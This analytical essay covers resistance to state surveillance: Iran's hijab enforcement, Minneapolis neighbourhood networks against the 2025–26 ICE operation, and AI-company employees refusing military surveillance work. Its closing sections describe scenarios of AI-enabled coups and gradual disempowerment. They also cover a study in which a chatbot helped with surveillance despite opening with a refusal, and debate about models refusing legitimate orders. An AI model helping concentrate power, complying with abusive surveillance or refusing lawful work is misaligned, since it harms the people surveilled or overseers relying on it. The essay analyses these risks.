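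The state could risk that choice because an uncovered woman does not threaten to remove anyone from power. During the war, women without headscarves appeared at pro-government rallies and on state television, and one carried an Iranian flag and said she was proud of her husband in the military. The more common refusal becomes, the less it reveals about whether someone opposes the government. In Kuran's terms, these women stopped falsifying their preference about clothes, but many may still have been hiding what they thought of the country's rulers.

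Officials who feared another uprising over the hijab were also prepared to crush one. They still had reason to fear one, because a massacre harms even a government that survives it. The repression in January varied with what people demanded and how many came out. Because the demands widened as the crowds grew, it is hard to say which mattered more to the men who gave the orders.

Bayat thinks everyday refusal keeps people mobilised, so the refusal can become part of a larger struggle. The 2022 protests fit this well because they began over the headscarf. The fit is less clear for the protests that began in December 2025, which started over the economy. Women who had defied the hijab rules for years may have found it easier to join them, but to show that, we would need to know who protested first and what they had done before.

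### Protest after the massacre

The killings and the war stopped the mass protests, but smaller ones continued. On 14 November 2026, 13 oil and gas workers died when their bus overturned near Abdanan, a mainly Kurdish town of about 24,000 people. Three days later, after one of the funerals, people gathered to demand that officials resign. bianet's *İran* cites an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, which put the crowd at 200 to 300 people at first and later at 1,000. As after the Urumqi fire, mourners blamed officials for the deaths, and some then denounced the country's ruler. The Times of Israel's *Protesters rally in southwestern Iran after 13 refinery workers killed* (2026) describes an AP-verified video in which they chant "Death to the dictator!"

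They took a serious risk. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Mai Sato, said that week that the authorities had in recent months executed at least 39 people over the January protests, at least five of them in public. Abdanan had been a centre of unrest in January, so its people knew what the security forces might do.

The following week the authorities launched an AI system to map neighbourhood resources and deliver social services through mosques and the Basij, a militia that helped suppress the protests. Vilches Arguello reports that the system is also meant to identify influential local people. Critics fear that the Basij will use it to find opponents, although there is no evidence yet that it has. A list of influential people would be of little use against women who refuse the headscarf without following a leader, but it could be more dangerous in a town like Abdanan, where a protest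 may depend on a few trusted residents.

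## Minneapolis: neighbourhood networks against immigration raids

In the winter of 2025–26, thousands of residents of Minneapolis and neighbouring St Paul followed federal immigration agents, filmed them and warned neighbours that they were coming. Others took food to immigrants who were afraid to leave home. The agents used number plates to find out who was watching them, much as Iran's police had used plates to find women who were breaking a rule.

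The agents were part of Operation Metro Surge, an operation to find and deport immigrants living in Minnesota illegally. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced it in December 2025. Most of the agents worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and many of the rest worked for the Border Patrol.

### From scattered arrests to two killings

On 18 November, before the operation had a name, a crowd of residents gathered outside a St Paul paper factory and tried to block ICE's vehicles, according to the anarchist publisher CrimethInc. Sullivan (2026), in *What Minnesota resistance really looks like*, reports scattered arrests in December and a rapid escalation in early January. By late January, at least 2,000 ICE and 1,000 Border Patrol officers were in the area, and ICE said it had arrested more than 3,400 people. Local officials said agents stopped people, including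 off-duty Black and Latino police officers, seemingly at random to demand citizenship papers.

On 7 January an ICE officer shot and killed 37-year-old Renee Good in her car. DHS officials said she had driven at him and he had acted in self-defence. *Judge rules federal agents in Minneapolis immigration operation can’t detain or tear-gas* (2026), an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, states that he shot her as she drove away. On 23 January unions, clergy and community groups held a general strike. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, between 50,000 and 100,000 people marched that day and over 700 businesses closed.

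The next morning federal agents killed Alex Pretti, who was filming them with his phone. Trump administration officials called both Good and Pretti domestic terrorists. Pretti was carrying a gun, but according to video analysis reported in Axios' *How Minnesota's rapid responders track ICE agents in real time*, he never brandished it and agents had taken it from him before they shot him.

In Granovetter's model, Good's death should have kept people away, because it showed that joining was more dangerous than they had thought. Yet a volunteer told Sullivan that offers to help had risen sharply afterwards, and Axios also reported the growth. Anger may have lowered people's thresholds for joining. But DHS had announced a huge expansion of the operation the day before Good died, so some people may have volunteered because there were suddenly far more agents on their streets.

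### How many people took part

The most detailed estimate comes from Andrew Fahlstrom, who helps run Defend the 612, a hub that connects volunteers with their local group. In Mother Jones' *Meet the Minneapolis Neighbors Standing Up to ICE by the Thousands*, he says that 12,000 people, or 3.46% of the city's adults, had joined chats covering several neighbourhoods. He thought at least three times as many were in smaller groups, and doubled that to include people who gave lifts, bought groceries or raised money for rent. That would be about 72,000 people, or one adult in five.

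Only the 12,000 figure looks like a count, but a person can join several chats, or join one and never go out. Fahlstrom said he could not track a fraction of what was happening. Sullivan and Axios, whose reporters went out with volunteers, more cautiously wrote "thousands". If the 12,000 figure is roughly right, there were about four people in the chats for every federal agent.

### What the volunteers did

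Sullivan describes dozens, perhaps hundreds, of local networks that communicated through encrypted apps. Some volunteers reported federal vehicles, and others went to where agents stopped. They filmed, blew whistles and called out legal advice to the person being arrested. Elsewhere, people stood watch outside schools, drove immigrants to work and delivered food.

An Axios reporter spent a shift with HwaJeong Kim, a St Paul city councillor who volunteered as an observer. A week before Pretti's death, the reporter saw more than 40 people gather within half an hour of a sighting. Kim said neighbours also came out of their houses as soon as they heard whistles. A whistle loud enough for the whole street creates common knowledge in Chwe's sense.

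People with very different participation thresholds could find a way to help. Someone who would never stand near an armed agent could buy groceries for a nearby family without waiting to see how many others would help. Many volunteers also worked with near strangers. One woman, who had patrolled for hundreds of hours under the nickname Sunshine, knew few of her colleagues' real names.

Some encounters became violent. Sullivan describes an afternoon when protesters screamed at agents, threw snowballs and tried to block their vehicles, and the agents responded with pepper balls and tear gas. Activists disagreed about tactics. A group in Maryland told its volunteers not to use whistles, because the noise could make agents more aggressive towards the person they were detaining.

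### Neighbours who already knew each other

Fahlstrom lives within three blocks of where a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. During the protests that followed, his neighbours set up a chat for a three-by-three-block area. They kept it going for years with block parties, news of power cuts and pictures of lost cats. When ICE moved into other cities in 2025, they started a larger chat for two neighbourhoods. Before the December arrests, they ran two training sessions on using whistles, which drew about 300 and 200 people.

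The Conversation's *How Anti-ICE Organizing in Minnesota Reactivated Mutual Aid Networks* (2026) connects the response to the same period. Daniel Cueto-Villalobos, a doctoral candidate at the University of Minnesota who studies social movements, said on a podcast from The Conversation that the groups dated back to the Covid pandemic as well as Floyd's murder. The Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that networks led by immigrants and refugees had spent years preparing, so the response "was not spontaneous". Activists also borrowed methods from Los Angeles and Chicago, where ICE had already carried out large operations.

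The response in Minneapolis therefore differed from the response to many disasters, in which emergent groups form only after the event. However, organisers will remember how they met, so asking them is a poor way to find out whether the old ties were necessary. Comparing neighbourhoods that had block chats in 2020 with similar ones that did not would be a better test. *Operation Metro Surge in Central Minnesota* (Dos Santos, 2026) emphasises how different events were outside the Twin Cities, but it is a personal account built around two events, and rural areas differ from Minneapolis in far more than their history of protest.

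### Whether funded groups drove the protests

Critics of the protests also doubt that they were spontaneous, but for a different reason. According to the Washington Examiner's *Liberal activists use aggressive ‘ICE Watch’ tactics to target federal officers* (2026), well-funded progressive groups organised some of the biggest protests and specialise in making demonstrations look spontaneous. One of these groups, the national organisation Indivisible, has received more than $7.5 million from the billionaire George Soros's philanthropy. Its Minneapolis group trained observers and called for a protest within hours of Good's death. Unions organised a march in December that drew thousands.

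This is reasonable evidence about the marches, since a general strike needs unions, which have staff and mailing lists. But the same article concedes that the groups tracking ICE tended to have less money and be more diffuse, and it traces some of their chats to 2020. Federal investigators used subpoenas to look for people financing "domestic terrorism", a search that Sledge (2026) calls fruitless in *Trump Wanted Minnesota 15 Case to Be Another Prairieland*.

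Money mattered most for relief. Mutual aid efforts raised millions of dollars, according to an NPR summary on KVCR's *Operation Metro Surge* page, and the City of Minneapolis published a list of foundations that accepted donations. These donations paid for things like food and rent, so they are weak evidence that anyone paid for the patrols. There is therefore some evidence that funded groups drove the marches, but very little that they drove the neighbourhood networks.

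### What agents could look up

Agents carried a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The Journalist's Resource's *Federal surveillance tools and tactics* cites a DHS inventory showing that the app captures faces, fingerprints and identity documents, and uses AI models to match them to government records. DHS bought the system from NEC, a Japanese company. According to court documents, the app has been used more than 100,000 times since its launch in June 2025, though that total covers far more than Minnesota.

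DHS says the app has a "deliberately high matching threshold", so it will sometimes fail to identify people. But NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* reports that agents detained some people the app had not identified. A lawyer in Oregon said that agents scanned his client, a farmworker, twice and got a wrong result both times.

Agents also used number plates to identify people. On 14 January, agents scanned a car's plate and learned that its owner had no legal status, according to Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site. The driver fled, and the chase ended at a house where immigration officers shot another man in the leg. Plate checks could also lead agents to the wrong person. In St Cloud, Border Patrol agents stopped a van whose owner was in the country lawfully. Prosecutors later conceded that the stop had "no legal basis", according to FOX 9's *Federal judge urges misconduct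 probe into immigration agents*.

Minnesota had stopped ICE from getting its vehicle records through a national data exchange, but NPR's experts pointed out that ICE could buy similar data from brokers. ICE also had ELITE, an app made by the software company Palantir that maps where people who may be deportable are likely to live. It draws partly on home addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A system like this makes ICE depend on its suppliers and on the employees who keep the software running.

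### Whether the app made arrests faster

Akbar, in *In South Minneapolis*, a resident's account of the winter, argues that arrests became much harder to delay once agents started using Mobile Fortify. Before that, on a freezing day in December, dozens of agents tried to detain two men on a building site in the suburb of Chanhassen. The men climbed onto a roof, and dozens of neighbours came to disrupt the arrest. One man left in an ambulance, and ICE later took him into custody. The other stayed on the roof until the agents had gone. After agents started using Mobile Fortify, Akbar writes, arrests took minutes. Fahlstrom said they were over within four minutes.

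If so, most of the 40 people Axios saw would have arrived too late to witness a typical arrest. Fahlstrom gave this as a reason for keeping the groups so local.

The app may not have been the main cause. ICE had launched it six months before the stand-off in Chanhassen, and there were many more agents in Minnesota by January. Akbar also mentions that agents changed their cars and swapped tactical gear for ordinary clothes. Agents who have seen a crowd gather have good reason to hurry, with or without an app. Separating these explanations would require a record of how long arrests took with and without a scan.

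### "We're going to take you home"

In late January a Minneapolis woman named Emily followed an ICE vehicle into a car park. Someone in the vehicle photographed her and her car. As she was leaving, an agent pulled up beside her, called her by name, shouted that they were going to take her home and recited her address. Emily was too frightened to drive home and waited in a restaurant for hours. More than 30 people described similar encounters in sworn statements for a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

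It is usually unclear how the agents identified observers. But they addressed another observer, Elle, by the name of her wife, the car's registered owner. That mistake could have come from a licence plate check, but not from a correct face match. Iran's headscarf app also identifies car owners by their plates.

There is firmer evidence of facial recognition in a criminal investigation. Federal prosecutors charged 15 activists in June 2026 with conspiring to impede officers. FOX 9's *15 alleged Antifa members return to court in Minneapolis over anti-ICE protests* describes DHS reports showing that investigators used Clearview AI, whose software searches images from the internet, to compile pictures of one defendant, Isaac Sant. Much of the other work in those reports was traditional undercover surveillance. Agents attended meetings, secretly recorded some of them, noted number plates outside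 and joined a Signal chat. DHS said it was looking for "violent opportunists" who used protests as cover.

In February 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told a congressional hearing that there was no database of protesters. A month earlier, an agent in Maine had told a woman filming him that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The agent may only have been trying to scare her, but CNN, as cited by Sahan Journal, found that DHS had asked agents in Minneapolis to gather pictures, licence plates and identifications of protesters "in one consolidated form". According to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can reach border officers.

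Lyons's denial could still be literally true if ICE kept information on protesters in its general case records, but the distinction would matter little to an observer whom border officers pulled aside because of that information.

### Who stopped watching

Some patrollers stepped back from patrolling after agents photographed them, according to Mary Anne Ligeralde Quiroz, co-founder of a St Paul cultural centre. Michael Khalili kept patrolling for longer. NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) reports that agents repeatedly photographed him and his car. In March, a day after one tense exchange, the government revoked his membership of a fast-track scheme for travellers. It restored the membership after a journalist asked about it.

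Khalili had continued after being identified, but he stopped when the June indictment made prosecution a realistic prospect. One charge was for following ICE vehicles across a state line in May, on the same day that an officer had warned Khalili he could be charged for following ICE. His wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children.

These cases show that monitoring and the threat of prosecution deterred some people, but they don't show how many. The networks were growing in January while agents were photographing their members, though they might have grown faster otherwise.

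Residents also set up their own surveillance. Volunteers shared the plate numbers of federal vehicles and circulated pictures of agents. Garrett Guntly, a tech executive, installed more than 20 cameras on neighbours' property. Longreads quotes his explanation of why they agreed, "The government's already watching me. Why not my neighbors?" Kim said that many volunteers mainly wanted to collect evidence for lawsuits and to challenge official accounts. But a mistaken entry in a shared list could bring a crowd to someone with no connection to ICE. The Washington Examiner also reports that a hotel worker leaked the names, email addresses and photographs of ICE officers staying there.

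### Obstruction and danger to officers

DHS accepts that people may observe its officers but says it will act if they obstruct an operation, which is a federal crime. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said protesters in Minneapolis had assaulted officers and vandalised their vehicles. She also claimed that assaults on DHS officers had risen by more than 1,300% and death threats by more than 8,000%. Without a starting figure, a 1,300% rise could mean an increase from 10 assaults to 140 or from 1,000 to 14,000.

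The volunteers openly wanted fewer arrests. Kim told Axios that they believed large numbers of witnesses deterred agents from detaining more people, and guidelines for observers noted that agents often left when people made noise. It is less clear whether this counts as obstruction. On 16 January Judge Katherine Menendez ruled that safely following agents at an appropriate distance does not by itself justify stopping a car, but a higher court reversed her order, so it did not settle the question.

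The government's record in court does not support its broadest claims. In January, Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, publicised charges against 16 people accused of assaulting or impeding officers. By December 2026 prosecutors had dropped or asked to drop all 16 cases, according to FOX 9's *All 16 ICE assault cases touted by former AG Pam Bondi*. Over half of all assault charges from the US attorney's office had also ended in dismissal. About half of the 16 defendants had entered diversion programmes, which let people avoid trial but do not clear them. Judges also questioned whether some officers had told the truth. In the St Cloud case, a magistrate found probable cause that a Border Patrol agent had committed perjury, which the US attorney, Daniel Rosen, disputed.

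The allegations against the 15 activists are more serious. Offenhartz and Vancleave's *Federal prosecutors charge 15 with impeding agents during Minn. ICE crackdown* reports that prosecutors accuse them of throwing blocks of ice at vehicles and blockading federal buildings. According to Talking Points Memo's *MN U.S. Attorney Won’t Say Whether Officers Were Harmed*, the indictment alleges that one defendant told his followers to get their guns, and that another followed an officer to the area around his home. An officer could reasonably find that frightening, even though Rosen would not say whether anyone had been hurt. If the allegations are true, a small group endangered or threatened officers, but that is little evidence of how the thousands of people who filmed arrests or watched school gates behaved.

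The defendants also gained allies because of the investigation. Many of the 15 call themselves anarchists, and Sledge reports that established groups had been wary of them. Powerful unions raised money for the defence after learning that undercover agents had infiltrated unions and nonprofits. MPR News' *Right-leaning groups say MN 15 prosecution violates free speech of anti-ICE activists* (2026) reports that conservative legal groups joined civil liberties organisations in asking the judge to make prosecutors release documents. In October the court was still considering what evidence a jury could hear.

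### What the courts did for observers

Menendez's January order in the ACLU's case barred agents from detaining or tear-gassing peaceful protesters who were not obstructing them. She found a persistent pattern of "chilling conduct", according to MS NOW's *Court blocks ICE agents from detaining peaceful protesters in Minneapolis*. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that the appeals court had overturned the order by 31 January, when Menendez refused state officials' separate request to suspend the whole operation.

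In September she dismissed the ACLU's case because the operation had ended and the plaintiffs no longer faced immediate harm. FOX 9's *ACLU ICE lawsuit over use of force during Operation Metro Surge dismissed* reports that she also refused to make DHS hand over its policies and communications. The plaintiffs had asked for the government's records about them to be deleted, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit alleging ICE agents violated protesters' constitutional rights during Operation Metro Surge*, but they did not get this. A short operation can end before a court decides whether the monitoring was legal, and the government can still have the records afterwards.

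Other cases continue. On 10 September the nonprofit Common Cause and several observers, including Khalili, asked a court in Washington to bar federal agencies across the country from intimidating people who watch immigration enforcement. In October a New York judge refused to dismiss a suit by unions over the use of AI to monitor what noncitizens do online (Clough, 2026, *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*).

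Courts did more for the people ICE had detained. Akbar writes that Minnesota's federal court received almost as many petitions for release in January as it had between 2016 and 2024, and that judges were granting them. ICE then began moving detainees out of state, often within eight hours.

### Why the operation ended

Two days after Pretti's death, Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, replaced the Border Patrol commander Gregory Bovino as head of the operation. In February Homan announced that it was ending. Most agents left, and those who stayed changed their tactics. The prosecutors counted more than 4,000 arrests from the operation, so the networks had not stopped it from working.

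The courts probably had little influence on the decision, since the appeals court had already removed the main restriction on agents. The timing suggests that the killings led to it, especially the killing of Pretti. The leadership had stayed the same through weeks of patrols, but it changed within two days of his death, and the White House became more conciliatory.

The killings might have had less effect without the videos. Khalili argued that the official account of Pretti was discredited only because of bystander footage. The networks had encouraged thousands of people to film, although a passer-by might have done so anyway. It is not clear how active Good or Pretti had been in any observer group. The march on 23 January also showed how widespread opposition was, but Pretti died the next morning, so the effects of the two events cannot be separated. The administration may also have decided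 that it had made enough arrests.

Fahlstrom believed the networks had kept more people safe than anyone could ever track. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test if those people can't be counted. It would help to compare arrests per agent in neighbourhoods with strong and weak networks, if the comparison accounted for agents choosing to go where more immigrants lived.

Research published since the operation mostly concerns its effects on residents. In a study by the University of California, San Diego, nearly 60% of Twin Cities residents said they had become less likely to trust local police, and about 40% said they had become less likely to seek help from the authorities, according to the Latin Times. Fahlstrom had described the Minneapolis police as relatively hands-off, so residents may have blamed the police for federal actions or for failing to stop those actions. The study did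 not measure whether people turned to neighbours instead.

By May, with most agents gone and residents tired, donations to mutual aid were dwindling, although immigrants still needed help. Meanwhile, ICE wanted to give its face-scanning app to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). Local police could keep using the app after an operation ended and federal agents left.

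## Employees who refuse to build or run surveillance systems

The immigration agents in Minneapolis depended on people elsewhere, including engineers at the companies that supplied their software. If enough of these engineers had refused the work, ICE would have had to do without the tools or find another supplier. Such refusals achieve less when an authority can easily replace the people who refuse, and AI may soon make replacing them much easier.

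### Why rulers depend on their staff

In the 1970s, the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on rulers' dependence on the people who obey them. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes and technicians to keep equipment working. These people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a belief that the ruler has a right to command. If enough of them stop obeying, the ruler can't get anything done.

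*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about modern states. Even a totalitarian government is restrained by its need for people to staff its security forces. If it badly mistreats the groups its police and soldiers come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, though those that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

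Critics of Sharp usually reply that staff seldom refuse and are often punished when they do. In Iran in January 2026, enough of the security forces obeyed orders that they killed thousands of people within two days. The Moscow metro dismissed workers who had merely signed up for a rally. Even in Leipzig, local leaders contributed at least as much as reluctant troops to the decision not to shoot.

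A count of refusals understates how much the possibility of refusal restrains rulers, because a ruler who expects soldiers to disobey an order may never give it. Quiet refusals, such as a clerk losing a file, also leave little trace.

A refusal also has more effect when the person is hard to replace. If 5% of 2,000 police officers refuse to break up a march, the commander can send the other 1,900. One engineer on a team of 20 is also 5%, but if only she understands the face-matching system, her refusal could stop it for weeks.

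### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven with Google, using object-recognition software to analyse drone footage faster. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018. According to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* ("Hundreds of engineers at Google and OpenAI unite to block military use"), management let the contract lapse and published a set of ethical principles for AI.

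The employees changed what Google did, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that Maven continued after Google's contract ended in 2019. By early 2026 Palantir's Maven system had reportedly incorporated a language model that searches and summarises intelligence reports. The protest may have delayed the programme or made it more expensive, but to stop it, employees would have had to persuade every company capable of doing the work to refuse it.

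Refusal is more feasible when few people have the necessary skills. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the argument that AI researchers and engineers have unusual bargaining power because they are in short supply. They also share a fairly coherent culture, which helps them organise. But people who can easily change jobs have less need to organise, since they can quit a project they dislike and leave it to others.

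Reis thought employees' resistance had weakened by late 2025, even as AI companies took on more military work. Some of the evidence for this came from outside the academic literature. In an earlier protest, Google and Amazon workers wrote an anonymous letter asking their employers to cancel a contract with Israel because they feared it would be used against Palestinians. Anonymity protects the people who sign, but nobody can be encouraged to sign by seeing a friend's name on the letter.

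### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the management of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused a government demand over surveillance. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use technology it buys for any lawful purpose, without private vendors dictating how.

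The Pentagon had a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do. According to Fanpage.it's *L'IA non deve uccidere* ("AI must not kill"), Anthropic considered the technology too unreliable for autonomous weapons and saw AI-based mass surveillance as a direct risk to fundamental freedoms. It also argued that the law had not kept up with AI, so a promise to stay within the law might still permit very intrusive surveillance. The Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled out mass surveillance, but this does not show that it was planning any.

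In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", according to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose much more than the $200 million.

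Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also noted that, days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology.

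On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling does not cover the rest of the federal government.

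In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

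Judge Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises the government in public, but it does not require the government to remain a customer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* notes that the ruling also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. A company that declines surveillance work without saying so publicly may therefore have less protection than Anthropic had.

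### Support from employees at rival companies

During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Employees of Google and OpenAI also published a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided".

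In the letter, employees accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is Chwe's argument about common knowledge, applied to companies. If Google and OpenAI would each refuse as long as the other did, fear alone could make both sign. Publishing their employees' views might help prevent that.

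But the companies may not have wanted the same thing as the employees who signed the letter. If Google would rather take the contract when OpenAI refuses it, then learning that OpenAI will refuse makes the contract more attractive to Google. Employees who object to surveillance on principle would probably still want Google to refuse. Companies competing for revenue may prefer to accept, in which case the letter could do little unless employees also made accepting the contract damaging to their employers.

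The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, which rose to 65 and 350 by 27 February, and in March Clubic put the total at nearly 1,000. The organisers asked for proof of a company email address to confirm that signers were current or former employees, so colleagues could trust the count. Early signatures may have made later signers feel safer, as in a cascade. But the dispute was also getting more attention by the day, and many people may have signed as soon as they heard of the letter, regardless of how many others had.

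Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the 350 signatories were fewer than 0.4% of its staff. A few hundred signatures would matter more if they came from the people who train the models than from across the company, but the totals do not separate the two groups. The signatories asked their leaders to refuse but were not refusing to work themselves, so the letter does not show what they would have given up to get what they wanted.

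OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that officially kept a ban on mass surveillance, though Clubic reported doubts about whether the agreement's limits would hold if the law changed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that he wanted the same safety limits as Anthropic. Employees were organising at the time, but he may have wanted the limits anyway.

Google signed too. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, the researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in. He drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, which he says nobody evaluated, and he eventually left. This is one participant's account, and he has strong views. But if management was set on signing, his departure removed an opponent of the deal.

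Later that month, employees coordinated across more companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,134 employees asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter wasn't about surveillance, so it doesn't indicate how many signatories would refuse surveillance work, but it shows that more than a thousand people at competing companies can take a public position together. They may have found this position easier to take because a government limit would also apply to their employers' rivals.

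### If software replaces the staff

Sharp assumes that rulers need people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a leader could end that need by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' work. Once in power, the leader could even replace the people who had helped.

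Kulveit and colleagues expect a slower version, in which no one has to plan a coup. Governments automate because rival states are doing so, because it saves money, and because AI systems under their control don't take bribes or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Each step may improve public services, but over time the state needs its citizens less. AI may also help it predict unrest and stop it before it pressures the government.

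Both are arguments about the future and don't measure how much of a state's work AI does now. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any that existed, including robots able to replace soldiers. It added that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The surveillance systems described so far show roughly which jobs AI has already changed.

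| Work | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a crowd | compares faces with a watchlist and sends alerts | draw up the list and stop the person |
| Reading posts and reports | flags posts and summarises documents | decide what to do about them |
| Making arrests | helps officers find and identify people | nearly all the physical work |
| Trying and jailing people | supplies matches that police use as evidence | hear cases and guard prisoners |
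| Maintaining the systems | writes much of the code | set priorities, check results and repair equipment |

Automation has gone furthest in watching and reading, and has done much less to replace the people who use force. It has already changed who does the work in Chinese police departments, where those that bought facial recognition later hired fewer people and gave a larger share of recruits desk jobs. In Moscow, the Sfera system could send an alert within moments, but officers still had to go to the platform and detain the person. In Minneapolis, agents had a face-scanning app, but thousands of them still came.

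Robots could eventually do this work too. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Even a cheap robot is of little use for arrests if it can't hold a struggling person without injuring them.

The check on rulers could weaken long before robots make arrests. It depends on whether an authority needs more people than would obey any order it gave. Suppose a hypothetical authority has 100,000 officers, of whom 3,000 would carry out any order. If a crackdown takes 20,000 officers, most of those involved may have doubts, and the authority has to worry about what they will do. If software finds people so efficiently that 3,000 officers are enough, the authority can use only the loyal ones.

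The same change gives more leverage to the people who keep the software running. If 3,000 officers need one matching system to control a city, a few dozen engineers could do more to stop them than thousands of police could have done before. But an authority can choose a few dozen people for their loyalty, pay them very well and watch them closely.

Companies may also come to need fewer engineers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own researchers, who are their scarcest and most valuable workers. It warns that a company could then accumulate power without outsiders detecting it. By late 2024 AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then. The bargaining power that Reis describes comes from scarcity, so it should shrink as AI systems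 become able to do the same work. Employees who object to surveillance may therefore have more influence now than in a few years.

Resignation is a weaker form of protest when AI can replace the people who leave. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders agencies throughout the executive branch to install AI systems that put presidential directives first. Officials resign, and the president replaces them with software. A resignation may still warn the public, but an official who stays can at least delay the work or record what is happening.

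Governments won't necessarily automate as fast as the technology allows, so progress in AI research is only a loose guide to how quickly police forces and armies will need fewer people. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, although it fears that competition will lead them to rush. Police forces have to fund a system, train officers to use it and sometimes defend it in court.

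### Whether AI models could refuse instead

If AI systems do the work of police analysts and soldiers, developers could train them to decline some orders. Forethought recommends rules that make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. A model could be a better check than a person in one respect, since it has no job or family to protect.

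*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* found in October 2026 that the chatbot often gave substantive help with surveillance requests, sometimes even in answers that began with a refusal. Better training might fix this, but a model can also fail to refuse because it has no information about what its work is for. Delhi Police bought facial recognition to trace missing children but later reportedly used it on political crowds. A model given two sets of photographs to compare may be unable to distinguish these uses, while a human analyst in the same office would probably hear what the comparison was for.

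Refusal by models is also easier to remove than refusal by employees. An authority that wants to overcome the doubts of 1,000 analysts has to persuade, frighten or replace them one at a time, and some may warn the press. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work, whoever controls the model's training can change how every copy responds. Forethought's proposal to buy from several suppliers would help, provided the suppliers' models don't all have the same weakness.

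The Washington appeals court has made refusal a commercial disadvantage. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected to a possible Pentagon operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have had hostile intent. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a model because it might refuse, which gives developers who want military contracts a reason to train their models to refuse less.

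The Pentagon has reason to fear that models will refuse legitimate orders. If a model mistakes a hostage rescue for an unlawful attack, people could die. An officer who doubts an order can ask what it is for and later explain the refusal to a court, while a model may give the same wrong answer to every unit using it at once. Unelected executives at a few companies also currently set most of the limits on what models will do.

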